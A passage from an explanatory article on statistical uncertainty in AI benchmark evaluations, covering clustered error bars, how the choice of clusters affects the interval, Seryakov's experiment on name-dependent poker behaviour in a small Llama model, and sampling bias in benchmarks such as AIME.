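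If the claim were only about new questions on these 12 contracts, the interval would be 4.0 ± 3.4 points, and A's lead would be statistically significant.

The company can also use these results to plan a larger test. If the variances stayed the same, using 24 contracts with 20 questions each would narrow the interval for the difference to about ±2.8 points. Asking 40 questions about each of the same 12 contracts would narrow it to about ±3.3.

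### Objections to more elaborate intervals

Computing the clustered interval in the example took one standard deviation and one multiplication, and it needs only the answers the evaluator already has. Collecting repeated answers costs money, but the evaluator can skip them if a pilot shows little variation between attempts.

A more serious objection is that the choice of clusters is often a matter of opinion. The company could have clustered its contracts by supplier or by the lawyer who drafted them, and each choice would have given a different interval. Naming the clusters before seeing the scores keeps the evaluator from picking the ones that give the narrowest interval, and publishing the cluster labels lets others check the result. Using the naive formula is also a choice, because it treats every item as its own cluster.

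The strongest objection is that sampling error may be the smaller part of the problem. Seryakov argues this in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, drawing on experience in particle physics, where researchers report systematic and statistical errors separately. Seryakov asked a small Llama model to play one poker hand against opponents with different names, 400 times per name. The model seemed sexist when tested with one male and one female name, but with ten names it seemed instead to treat particular names differently. At a higher temperature, the affected names changed and some effects reversed.

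With 400 runs, a 95% interval for the chance of a raise is at most ±4.9 points, and it would not have shown any of this. Seryakov advises researchers to vary every condition that should not matter, and then either add the resulting variation to the error bar or limit the conclusion to the conditions tested. Varying the conditions can make a study take ten times as long.

However, part of Seryakov's problem is clustering. For a claim about male and female names, each name is a cluster, and the first experiment had only one per sex. An evaluator who clustered by name would have seen that they couldn't compute an error bar, however many times the model played the hand. Temperature is different because a user normally chooses one setting, so the evaluator can state it. If the evaluator tests several prompt wordings or judges, the interval can include the variance they add.

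No such remedy exists for bias in how the items were chosen. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied entirely on random sampling. They cite AIME, a mathematics exam without calculators, whose writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Even a correctly clustered interval around an AIME score applies only to problems with such numbers, and adding more AIME problems would not show how the model handles harder arithmetic.
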